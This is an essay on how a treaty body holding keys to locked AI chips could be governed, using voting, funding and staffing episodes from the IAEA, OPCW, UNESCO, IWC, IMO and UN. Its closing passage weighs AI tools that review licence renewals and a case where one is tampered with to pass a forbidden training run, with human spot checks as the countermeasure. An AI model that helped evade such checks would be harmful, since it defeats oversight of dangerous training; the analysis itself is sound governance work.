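On 24 September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference voted on whether to exclude Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi research reactor the year before. A resolution that morning to suspend Israel's rights as a member received 43 votes in favour and 27 against, with 16 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983). It failed because suspension required two-thirds of the yes and no votes, which was 47.

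That afternoon Iraq tried another route. Delegations needed valid credentials, which are normally a formality, and a simple majority could reject them. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) sets out what happened:

1. Iraq's proposal to reject Israel's credentials tied at 40 votes each, so it failed.
2. After the president had announced the result, Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. On the advice of the agency's legal director, the president counted his vote.
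3. The United States appealed against this ruling and lost by 40 votes to 37.
4. Iraq's proposal therefore passed by 41 to 40, and the conference approved the amended resolution by 41 to 39.

Iraq argued that Israel had attacked the IAEA's own safeguards system, and that the Statute tied the agency to the principles of the UN Charter. The United States replied that the Statute allowed suspension only for persistent violations and only on the Board's recommendation, which the Board had not given. Denmark, which had also condemned the bombing, said the conference had in effect suspended a member by a simple majority. Denmark had the better argument, because the same states had failed to get a two-thirds majority that morning.

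The American, British and Italian delegations walked out, and the United States stopped its payments to the agency. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* notes that the vote had almost no practical effect on Israel because the conference had only an hour left. Congress would release $10 million of the overdue money only if the Board certified that Israel could participate fully. The United States was back by the 1983 conference, where it threatened to suspend its participation again if delegates rejected Israel's credentials.

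The walkout may have made later threats more believable. In October 1982 the International Telecommunication Union rejected a proposal to exclude Israel after the United States threatened to leave the union's conference and withdraw US funds, according to JTA's *State Department Pleased That ITU Rejected Move to Suspend Israel* (1982).

A keyholder's treaty that required a two-thirds vote to cut off a country's licences would give that country little protection if a simple majority could reject its developers' paperwork.

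### Palestine's admission to UNESCO

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, admitted Palestine as a member on 31 October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The admission followed UNESCO's rules, which require a recommendation from the Executive Board and two-thirds of the yes and no votes, at least 81 in this case.

The United States thought Palestinian statehood should come from negotiations with Israel. BBC News' *Palestinians get Unesco seat as 107 vote in favour* (2011) reports that the United States had said before the vote that it would stop funding UNESCO if Palestine was admitted. American laws from the early 1990s left the president little choice, because they banned payments to UN bodies that took that step. UNESCO lost its largest contributor's funding. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31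 December 2026.

The funding laws made the American threat credible, but 107 countries still voted yes. A leading AI state could pass a similar law requiring its companies to switch to unlocked chips if a keyholder made a particular decision. The law might deter the other members, but if it didn't, the government would have no room to compromise.

### A new power for the chemical weapons body

Until 2018 the OPCW's own inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but not say who. A joint team with the UN had named culprits in Syria, but its mandate ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed a renewal. The United Kingdom and 11 other countries then requested a special session of the OPCW's members (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

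On 27 June 2018 a special session of the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave its staff power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records 82 votes in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions. The 82 states in favour were 77% of those voting yes or no, but only 42% of the OPCW's 193 members.

Russia called the decision illegitimate. Its delegate argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave neither the members nor the staff a mandate to assign blame, and that only an amendment could grant one (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia could have blocked one alone. Supporters said that the convention already covered attribution. The convention tells members to take the measures needed to ensure compliance but does not mention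 naming culprits, so each side could find some support in the text.

The dispute continued over the budget for the new work. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 in favor, with eight abstentions, one vote short of the 28 needed to approve it. The full membership then passed it by 99 to 27. As with Bustani's dismissal, the larger body's easier voting rule decided the outcome.

Russia stayed in the OPCW but lost influence there. In November 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, member states did not re-elect it to the Executive Council. Even so, Wasil notes that the OPCW still had not opened an official investigation into Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine.

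A state that expects to lose a vote can attack the organization in other ways. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters. An attack on a keyholder might target its signing devices.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission's founding treaty, signed in 1946, aimed both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. In July 1982 the Commission's members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, just meeting the required three-quarters majority. Supporters pointed to decades of overhunting and poor data on how many whales were left. Japan thought an organization for managing whaling had no right to end it. Membership had roughly doubled since 1978, and many of the new members had no whaling industry.

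The treaty lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It went on killing whales under an exemption for scientific research and looked for allies to overturn the moratorium. In 2006 its side passed a non-binding declaration against the moratorium by 33 votes to 32, but it never came close to the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban. After losing another vote by 41 to 27 in September 2018, Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and gave up hunting in the Antarctic.

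The three-quarters rule that had made the moratorium hard to adopt then made it nearly impossible to repeal. Similarly, if a keyholder's treaty had a supermajority rule, then once enough states had changed the keyholder's purpose, a minority could prevent the others from changing it back.

### How the United States stopped a shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft plan in April 2025 to make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. The plan was due for adoption in October. In August, four US cabinet members rejected it as a global carbon tax in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*.

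*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek) draws on interviews with nine diplomats about what followed. American officials reportedly warned an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would not be able to leave their ships in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that the United States might bar them from entering. Several European delegates also reported threats of personal consequences, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. The US government denied making personal threats but had publicly promised sanctions, port fees and visa restrictions. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, told AFP that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years (TerraDaily).

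On 17 October 2025, the members voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent. Lloyd's List reports that the motion needed 54 votes, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides. Some countries that had backed the plan in April voted for the delay, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

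American pressure probably changed at least four votes, given how many countries reported being pressured and how narrow the margin was. But some members had doubts of their own, and Saudi Arabia was also lobbying members. Even if the motion had been defeated, adoption would still have needed a two-thirds majority. Delegates also disagreed about whether the rules should bind countries that stayed silent or only those that explicitly accepted them. Bureau Veritas, a ship-classification company, says this dispute hardened the divide.

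Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reports that the plan came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, called the dispute a test of whether multilateral organizations could defy the United States. The IMO did not do so at the meeting that ended on 4 December. The head of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned major flag states, where shipowners register their vessels, of consequences worth "billions of dollars" (MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026)).

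Most members still supported the original plan, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But they agreed to negotiate from a weaker outline that would let shipowners invest in clean-shipping projects, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Dominguez said that forcing a vote could have made the rules harder to carry out (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, said it might go to the International Court of Justice instead (ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026)).

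### What a vote costs

Governments can also buy votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid that developing countries received while they held a temporary seat with the aid they received in other years. American aid was 59% higher during a term, and aid from UN agencies was 8% higher. The typical member gained about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In years when the Council was most in the news, the gains rose to about $45 million and $8 million.

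Because the study compares each country with itself, permanent differences between countries, such as size or a long friendship with the United States, can't explain the result. The extra aid also arrived around a country's election to the Council and disappeared when its term ended, so the seat very likely caused the increase. But the study measured aid, not votes, so it can't show that any member voted differently. Some of the money may have rewarded countries for votes they would have cast anyway, and a seat gives a government more chances to ask American officials for help.

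Voting in the whaling commission is similarly hard to interpret. Strand and Tuman (2012) found that members who received more Japanese aid were more likely to vote with Japan, and a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, said openly in 2001 that aid was one of Japan's tools for winning support. Yet several of these members were island states that depend on fishing and may have sincerely agreed with Japan about using the sea's resources. Japan could have recruited countries that already agreed with it rather than changing anyone's mind. The distinction hardly mattered for the commission, because each new member had a vote either way.

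These sums are tiny compared with what a compute licence might be worth. Giving ten council members $45 million each would cost $450 million a year, while the stoppage in the previous section's invented example cost the leading AI state $1 billion a day. The members would presumably notice and ask for more. Threats can cost even less, because a government doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds.

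Secret ballots would make both methods harder, since nobody could check whether a state had voted as it promised. They would also stop citizens from finding out how their government had voted.

### Double majorities and weighted votes

A double majority requires a decision to pass two counts. When members of the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the member countries, and those supporters must have provided 60% of the money. A keyholder could require a majority of states and the support of states that together host more than half of all locked chips. Recruiting small countries would then achieve little, because they would add almost nothing to the second count.

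Weighting votes by compute is difficult because compute is so concentrated. Suppose the United States hosts 60% of the locked chips, China 20% and everyone else 20%. The United States would again have a veto. If the treaty capped each state at 30 points, the total would be 70 and a majority would need more than 35. China and the rest could then outvote the United States by 40 to 30, and the United States and the rest could outvote China by 50 to 20, but the rest could not outvote the two together. This is a sensible compromise on paper, though the United States and China would each have to accept that they could be outvoted.

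Weighted voting can also give power to the wrong states. At the IMO, countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Much of that tonnage is in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for foreign owners. Weighting by tonnage therefore gives a great power a few small countries to threaten. If AI companies could register chips wherever they liked, the same might happen to a keyholder that weighted votes by registered chips.

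### Protecting the mandate

Members could instead entrench the keyholder's mandate, so that changing its purpose required the consent of all or nearly all states. The OPCW's experience suggests they would then argue about what counts as a change. A treaty could send such disputes to a panel of judges, who would have to rule within 30 days. The new decision would not take effect before the ruling, and existing licences would continue in the meantime. A state might dispute every decision to obstruct the keyholder, so the treaty should probably require several states to bring a case together.

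The treaty should also require the same supermajority for any decision that cuts off a member's licences, whether the members call it a suspension, a budget cut or a rejection of credentials. Such a rule would have stopped Iraq's second attempt in 1982.

Too much entrenchment would be dangerous in a field that changes as fast as AI. If the treaty fixed a limit on training compute and developers then found a way to build the same models with a tenth of the compute, one state could block the others from lowering the limit. It would be better to entrench the keyholder's purpose and the rules about who signs, and let a supermajority revise the technical limits.

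### When a member leaves

Japan could leave the whaling commission and go on whaling because the commission had no control over its ships. A keyholder would still control the locked chips of a state that left, so its treaty would have to say what happened to them:

| What happens to the leaver's chips | Effect on a state that wants to leave | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| They stop after 12 months | It loses its locked compute | It uses the notice period to build unlocked chips |
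| They unlock permanently | It loses nothing | A faction that seizes the government can free its chips by leaving |
| The remaining members go on licensing them | It loses its vote but keeps its compute | It depends on the states that outvoted it |

Permanently unlocking a departing state's chips would defeat the purpose of the keys. Stopping the chips would give states the strongest reason to stay, but it would also give them a reason not to join, especially if they expect to be in the minority. Continuing to license the chips would harm ordinary users less. This could work if the treaty guaranteed the departing state the rules that applied before the disputed decision, although the members who had just changed those rules would have to keep applying the old ones to that state.

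The leaver might also hold a share of the key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the other four states could redistribute the key among themselves and a replacement. The leaver's old share would not work with the new shares, but it would still work with other old ones, and nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of its old share. If two of the remaining states had secretly kept theirs, they and the leaver could sign licences together for as long as the chips lasted.

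## Who pays for international secretariats, and what the money controls

A state can stop funding an international organization by leaving it or by staying and not paying. The United States did both in 2025 and 2026, when it left the WHO and fell more than $4 billion behind on its payments to the UN. The UN kept working, but with far fewer staff and at times almost no cash. A keyholder in the same position might have to let licences lapse because it could not pay the people who review them.

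### Dues and gifts

International organizations have two main kinds of income. Assessed contributions, or dues, are the sums members must pay under an agreed scale. The UN revises its scale every three years, based mainly on national income. Voluntary contributions are gifts, which donors often earmark for a purpose they choose.

The two kinds give a government different sorts of control. Members accept a legal duty to pay dues when they join, so a member that withholds them breaks an obligation and builds up a debt. A donor can end a gift, or move it to another project, without breaking any rule. The United States permanently stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2025 and cancelled about $380 million in grants to the UN Population Fund, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*

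| Body | Budget | How members fund it | Largest payer of dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, regular budget | $3.45 billion for 2026 | Dues | United States, 22% |
| UN, peacekeeping | $5.1 billion for 2026–27 | Dues | United States, about 26% |
| IAEA, regular budget | More than €400 million a year | Dues, with gifts for most technical aid | United States, about 25% |
| WHO | $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | Mostly gifts, many of them earmarked | China, about 20%, since the US exit |
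| OPCW | More than €80 million a year | Dues, with gifts for special projects | United States, 22% |

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes that each organization defines and tracks arrears in its own way, which makes debts harder to compare than budgets. The United States owed the UN $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping on 30 September 2026, according to the CRS report *United Nations Issues* (2026).

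Part of the peacekeeping debt exists because the UN asks the United States for 26.15% of the peacekeeping budget, but an American law has capped the payment at 25% since 1994. On a budget of $5.1 billion, the gap adds about $59 million a year to the debt even if the United States pays the full amount its law allows.

### How the UN ran short of cash

The United States paid none of its regular UN dues in 2025. That autumn the UN went through its reserves, borrowing $250 million from its Working Capital Fund to cover the September payroll, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed international tribunals (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). A senior official had told member states that the tribunals' money was the "last liquidity buffer" (United Nations). The three loans totaled about $607 million, or two months of regular spending, but the UN still nearly ran out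 of cash in December.

On 30 December the General Assembly approved a 2026 budget $270 million, or about 7%, smaller than the previous one. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the budget also cut the number of posts by almost 19%. By October 2026 the secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Guterres was proposing to cut the budget by a further 1.2% for 2027 (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)).

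A smaller budget does not help much if members still don't pay. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August. He was relieved, however, by a change to an accounting rule. For 75 years the UN had credited unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, including members in arrears, even when the money was unspent only because members had never paid it. The General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, which saved the UN from having to return $420 million in January 2027. A keyholder's treaty should let it keep unspent money from the start.

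The United States owes over 90% of the regular-budget arrears, but many other states pay late. By 13 July 2026, only 120 of the 193 members had paid that year's dues in full, and 65 of those had paid at least 30 days late. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) says that China has tended to pay months after the deadline, largely because it wants control over UN issues. China had paid in full by September. A government that pays late can cause considerable trouble and still say that it meets its obligations.

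### The price of keeping a vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A UN spokesman quoted by China Daily stressed that the Secretary-General has no say in the matter.

The rule seems to have had some effect on the United States. In August 2026 experts warned that the country could lose its vote the following January, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. In September Washington paid $725 million towards the regular budget. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, quotes a UN spokesman as saying the payment removed the risk for 2027. The timing is consistent with the rule having prompted the payment, though the United States may have had other reasons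 to pay.

But a government can also use Article 19 to work out the least it must pay to keep its vote. A state with dues of $100 million a year can pay almost nothing for two years, then $100 million a year after that, and keep its vote while permanently owing nearly $200 million. The penalty also doesn't apply in the Security Council, where a permanent member keeps its veto however much it owes.

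A keyholder could suspend votes sooner, perhaps after six months. The IAEA has a rule similar to the UN's, and it prevented one Board member from voting on Iran in September 2026. Suspending the licences of a state in arrears would be a much stronger threat, but it would punish developers for their government's debts and give the keyholder a financial motive to refuse to sign.

### What the United States left, and what it kept

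Only members owe dues, so a state can lawfully stop paying by leaving. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, complaining of "unfairly onerous payments". The exit took effect a year later. The remaining members cut the WHO's planned budget by about a fifth and agreed to raise their own dues by 20%. In late 2025 the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026.

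On 7 January 2026 Trump told American agencies to stop participating in or funding 66 international organizations, including 31 UN entities. The list did not include the IAEA or the OPCW. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* notes that the administration had already signalled it would keep funding both, along with the UN agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications, while ending voluntary contributions to many others.

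In its next budget request, for the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress for about $292 million for the account that pays dues to international organizations, 79% less than the year before. That is less than 40% of what the United States owes for the UN's regular budget alone, but more than enough to cover its dues to the IAEA and the OPCW. Congress rejected similar cuts during Trump's first term and could do so again.

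The IAEA's safeguards are useful to Washington because inspectors can go where American officials cannot. They also restrict the agency's largest payers, the United States and China, very little. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they accept inspections only at civilian sites that they offer, so most inspections take place elsewhere. A keyholder, by contrast, would probably check developers most often in the countries that paid it the most. The IAEA's fairly secure funding is therefore weak evidence that those countries would keep paying a keyholder that refused them.

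### Lost capacity and changed decisions

A government that withholds money from an organization can weaken it without making it more obedient. In October 2025 the United States agreed to pay only about half of its peacekeeping dues for the year, and the UN said it would have to cut a quarter of its peacekeeping troops and personnel worldwide (Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All of Its UN Peacekeeping* (2025)). This reduced what the UN could do, but it does not show that any official reached a different conclusion to please Washington.

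The evidence that money influences financial decisions is better. In the late 1990s Congress held back nearly $1 billion and tied its release to reforms. The UN eventually lowered the American share of its regular budget from 25% to 22%, where it remains. In April 2026 the United States reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the Secretary-General changed the staff pension system and removed more senior posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

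In October 2026 Guterres proposed abolishing some senior posts and downgrading 14 others. It is hard to know how far this was a response to the American demand, because he had started his own reform programme in March 2025 and the UN was short of cash anyway. Yeo (2026) nevertheless told a congressional subcommittee that the UN had already delivered "concrete wins for American taxpayers".

A 2026 American law calls for written agreements giving US auditors timely access to the financial data of organizations that Congress funds, but by June 2026 no UN entity had signed one. A keyholder would need to be particularly careful with such a request, because its accounts might reveal which clusters its inspectors had visited.

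These disputes were mostly about budgets and management. They are weak evidence about whether staff would change a technical finding for money, and such a change would be much harder to detect. The American threat to withhold OPCW dues in 2002 helped remove José Bustani, but it worked through the votes of other states.

### What earmarks do to an agency

Donors also gain control, less visibly, by earmarking funds. Graham's *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces the growth of earmarking at the UN to rules that states adopted from the 1960s onwards, which let donors attach conditions to their gifts. Few people at the time expected the rules to matter much, and donors began to use them heavily only decades later. Earmarked gifts now make up more than half of the UN system's income. Graham worries that a governing board in which every member votes loses control of the work, because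 each donor in effect signs its own contract with the staff. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) reaches a similar view, and urges the next Secretary-General to refuse funding conditions that stop the UN from carrying out what its members agreed.

Earmarks also seem to make agencies less effective. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other organizations approved between 1990 and 2020. Projects with earmarked money were less cost-effective and performed worse. The proposed explanation is that donors ask for extra reports, which leaves staff less time to supervise the work.

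Donors might earmark money for difficult projects, which would produce the same pattern. The study tries to account for this for the World Bank with a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the earmark, and the result holds. But the study measures how well projects turned out, not whether staff favoured the donor.

At a keyholder, an earmark could affect the outcome of reviews even if every reviewer were honest. Suppose the United States paid for ten extra reviewers on condition that they worked only on Chinese applications. They would find more problems in Chinese training runs than their colleagues found in American ones, because they had more time to look. China could do the same with American applications. A keyholder should probably refuse earmarked money for any part of licence review, though it could accept a gift for a new building.

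Losing staff would also affect a keyholder's decisions more directly than it affects the UN's. Suppose a keyholder has just enough reviewers to handle 100 licence renewals a day, then loses 19% of those reviewers, the same share of posts cut in the UN's budget. Nineteen renewals a day would go unreviewed. If licences expire unless renewed, the chips they cover will stop, and a government that withheld funding will have caused wrongful refusals without asking anyone to refuse anything. If the remaining reviewers rush to keep up, they will miss more of the dangerous requests.

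### When one payer stops

Suppose a keyholding secretariat spends $200 million a year at a steady rate. Its largest payer owes 22%, or $44 million, and its second largest owes 20%, or $40 million. If everyone except the largest payer pays on 1 January, the secretariat has $156 million, which lasts for 78% of the year, or until about 12 October.

A reserve would postpone this. The UN's three emergency funds were worth about 16% of its annual budget, and the same share of the keyholder's budget would be $33 million. If the keyholder instead started with $100 million, or six months' spending, it would have $56 million left at the end of the first year and $12 million at the end of the second, and would run out late in the third.

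| Reserve at the start | Largest payer stops | Two largest payers stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | October, year 1 | End of July, year 1 |
| $33 million | December, year 1 | Late September, year 1 |
| $100 million | Early November, year 3 | Late August, year 2 |
| $200 million | Late November, year 5 | Late September, year 3 |

These dates are optimistic, since many UN members pay months late. But a real keyholder would cut its spending before the money ran out, and it could cut funding for the signing officers and their equipment last.

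Under a rule like Article 19, the largest payer would keep its vote until it owed $88 million, two full years of dues. By then, a keyholder with no reserve would have run out of money twice. Its members should therefore build a reserve before the first chip needs a licence, while the leading states still want the system to start.

### An endowment, a levy or a cap

An endowment would remove the need for annual payments. If its investments earned 4% a year after inflation, the keyholder would need $5 billion to produce $200 million a year, more than 30 times what the IAEA's fuel bank cost. Replacing only the largest payer's dues would take about $1.1 billion. The members could still vote to spend the endowment on something else or give it back, unless the treaty made that as hard as changing the keyholder's purpose. A country that held the assets could also freeze them, as the United States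 did with the ICC's American property in October 2026, when it sanctioned the whole court and not just individual officials. The keyholder would therefore have to spread its investments over several countries and currencies.

A reasonable argument against an endowment is that members could no longer discipline a keyholder by cutting its budget. They have few other peaceful ways to do so, and they might need one if a faction captured its staff.

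A levy on chips would raise the money from the industry. If developers installed five million locked chips a year, a levy of $40 a chip, which is trivial next to the price of an advanced AI chip, would bring in $200 million. It would be easy to collect because few firms make these chips. A levy on data centres would bring in steadier income because it would not depend on each year's chip sales, but the keyholder would have to collect it from many more companies.

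A levy might concentrate the keyholder's income in one country. In the previous section's invented example, the United States hosted 60% of the locked chips. If American data centres paid 60% of the levy, Congress could take away $120 million a year by forbidding them to pay, almost three times as much as it could by withholding dues of 22%. With no reserve, the keyholder would then run out of money in late May. The country with the most chips could therefore repeal the levy in practice, even though only the treaty's members could do so formally. A levy on each approved licence would be worse, because the keyholder would earn more by approving more.

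Capping each payer's share would directly reduce the concentration of funding. If no state could pay more than 10%, the loss of one payer would cost the keyholder at most $20 million a year, and a reserve of $100 million would last into the sixth year. The other members would have to raise their combined payments by 38%, from $116 million to $160 million. Members could afford this for a body of this size, but it would be much harder for the UN.

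The members could usually repeal a cap by the same vote that sets the scale of dues, and the states paying the extra 38% would press for repeal. The largest payers might be glad to pay less, as the United States was when it demanded that its share be cut to 22%. But they might also expect influence in proportion to their contributions, and a leading AI state that paid 10% could object to a keyholder controlled by the states that paid the other 90%.

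## Recruiting, rotating and influencing expert staff

Even with secure funding, a keyholder would need people who understand AI well enough to question the companies that build it. The IAEA and the OPCW need the same level of expertise in nuclear engineering and chemistry. Both usually let experts stay for no more than seven years, but have made exceptions to keep the ones they need most. A keyholder would probably find recruitment harder, because AI companies pay far more than international organizations.

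### The seven-year limit

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation", and most of its professional staff can serve only seven years in total. The limit does not cover language or support staff (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*).

The IAEA's limit is looser. According to a review by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU 2012), staff normally serve for five years, or exceptionally seven, but the Director General can give some of them long-term contracts. In late 2011, about 40% of professional staff had one, as did 54% of those in the safeguards department. A report from a Vienna think tank (VCDNP 2019) says the agency used to exempt inspectors in practice and began applying the limit to them only in the decade before 2019.

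Rotation brings in people with recent experience and opens posts to underrepresented nationalities. It also stops weak or entrenched staff from holding a post for decades. Recent experience would matter even more to a keyholder than to the IAEA, since someone who last trained a model seven years ago would know little about current methods. The IAEA calculated that employing one person for 14 years costs €76,000 more than employing two people for seven years each, though the value of what the first person had learned is hard to estimate.

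The IAEA's exceptions give its head some power over individual staff. The Joint Inspection Unit heard of two equally competent people whom the agency needed. One got a long-term contract and the other had to leave, because successive Directors General had informally capped such contracts at 40% of staff. The head of a keyholder could use the same discretion to reward compliant reviewers without giving an improper order.

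### Lost inspectors and rehired ones

In 2005 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, warned that the IAEA would lose more than half of its senior inspectors within five years. Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements* notes that uranium enrichment experts were especially scarce. The GAO blamed compulsory retirement at 62, not rotation, and later reported an agreement to raise the retirement age. Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued that the agency also had to reconsider its rotation policy and pay.

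Retirement is still the larger known cause of staff losses. IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) projected that 360 of its 1,136 regular professional staff would leave within seven years, 277 through retirement and 83 because they were on their final contracts. Another 199 posts were vacant, partly because budget problems had delayed hiring.

Replacing an expert is slow. In 2011 the IAEA took about 15 weeks to write a vacancy notice and another 23 to choose someone. New inspectors also need training, and IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) advertised a six-month course. At that pace, a replacement would be ready after nearly 15 months, even if the recruit could start immediately. If length of service had a fixed limit, a keyholder could at least predict departures and hire early.

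The OPCW has less freedom than the IAEA to keep staff, so its members have added exceptions to its tenure limit one at a time. They first let the Director-General rehire former inspectors in December 2014 (OPCW, 2019). Three years later the Executive Council called rehiring "a critical requirement" for continuity in the inspectorate. In 2023 the members acknowledged that the limit might be making the secretariat less effective, and allowed one-year extensions for up to ten people, with a maximum of three years of extensions each.

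Some governments blocked a wider rehiring rule that year because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Former staff come disproportionately from countries that already had many posts, so keeping expertise can conflict with distributing posts across regions. The compromise in OPCW (2025) lets former staff compete for up to 20 posts, normally after three years away. They can return only once, and the Council will review the arrangement in 2027.

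### Competing with AI companies

Experts who must leave after seven years have to think about their next job while they are still making decisions. For a keyholder's experts, many of the best jobs would be at the companies they had been reviewing.

The UN pays professional staff by grade, from P-1 to P-5 and then through the director grades. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives the net base pay from January 2026. Staff also receive a supplement that depends on living costs where they work. Anthropic's employees each cost the company over $100,000 a month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost £258 million in total according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026).

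| Employer and post | Pay or average cost per year |
|---|---|
| UN system, P-3 (a grade for IAEA inspectors) | $71,000–92,000 net, before the supplement |
| UN system, P-5 (senior expert) | $103,000–126,000 net, before the supplement |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff, 2025 | £65,000–145,000 |
| Anthropic, all employees | More than $1.2 million |
| OpenAI's British company, all employees, 2025 | About £2.3 million |

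Anthropic spends more on an average employee in nine months than a P-5 official at the top of the scale earns in net base pay in seven years. The Anthropic figure is the company's cost, not the employee's take-home pay, and most UN officials pay no national income tax. But even a 50% supplement to net base pay would bring the P-5 official to only about $190,000 a year.

Much of the difference is in shares. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Guardian*, says that OpenAI's British staff received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. Someone a keyholder hired from such a company might own a large stake in a developer whose requests they would review. They would have to sell it first or stay out of that developer's cases.

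Some experts will accept much less money to work at government AI institutes. Britain's institute pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil servants earn and has recruited from leading companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, planned in 2024 for about 140 staff. It hired technical specialists on fixed-term contracts that were generally open only to EU citizens. A keyholder that recruited worldwide would have a larger pool of candidates but would have to persuade people to move.

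People who give up most of their pay to work on AI safety may be unusually conscientious, but they may also be unusually worried about AI, so a developer could reasonably ask whether they would judge its request fairly.

A keyholder would not need to match company pay for everyone. Paying 20 experts $1 million each a year would take a tenth of the $200 million the keyholder spent annually in the previous section's example, though governments that pay their own officials far less might refuse to approve such salaries.

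### Experts whom governments pay for

Governments often offer to lend experts. Sixteen states, including China, Russia and the United States, have agreements to fund junior professionals at the IAEA, and they paid for 57 in the two years to June 2025. Lent experts are useful to an agency that is short of money, but Hammarskjöld's warning about officials on loan also applies to them.

The IAEA does not let donors pay inspectors' salaries. According to the Vienna think tank, the agency's Statute requires the regular budget to cover inspections, to keep them neutral. In the 1990s, rich countries lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than 100 military officers free of charge. Developing countries objected that they could not afford to do the same, and the General Assembly had the officers phased out by early 1999. UNSCOM, the UN inspection body that American intelligence used in Iraq, also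 relied heavily on staff lent by governments. Its successor employed its inspectors directly.

### What the staff must be able to judge

Some of a keyholder's work needs few experts. Software can check a signature, add up the computing a cluster has done and compare a chip's records with the developer's declaration. AI systems can also search a developer's code and logs for disguised training runs far faster than people can.

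People would still have to decide whether a ministry's stated purpose was believable, which of two rival governments could apply for a licence, and how much harm a refusal might do. They would also have to notice when a tool was wrong. The best AI systems come from the companies that a keyholder would be checking, so it would be sensible to use models from rival developers in different countries and investigate when the models disagreed.

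Spot checks by people would help, but slowly. Suppose an AI tool reviews every renewal, people re-examine a random 5%, and someone has tampered with the tool so that it passes one developer's forbidden run. The chance that people examine at least one of the developer's next 20 renewals is

1 − (0.95)²⁰ = 64%

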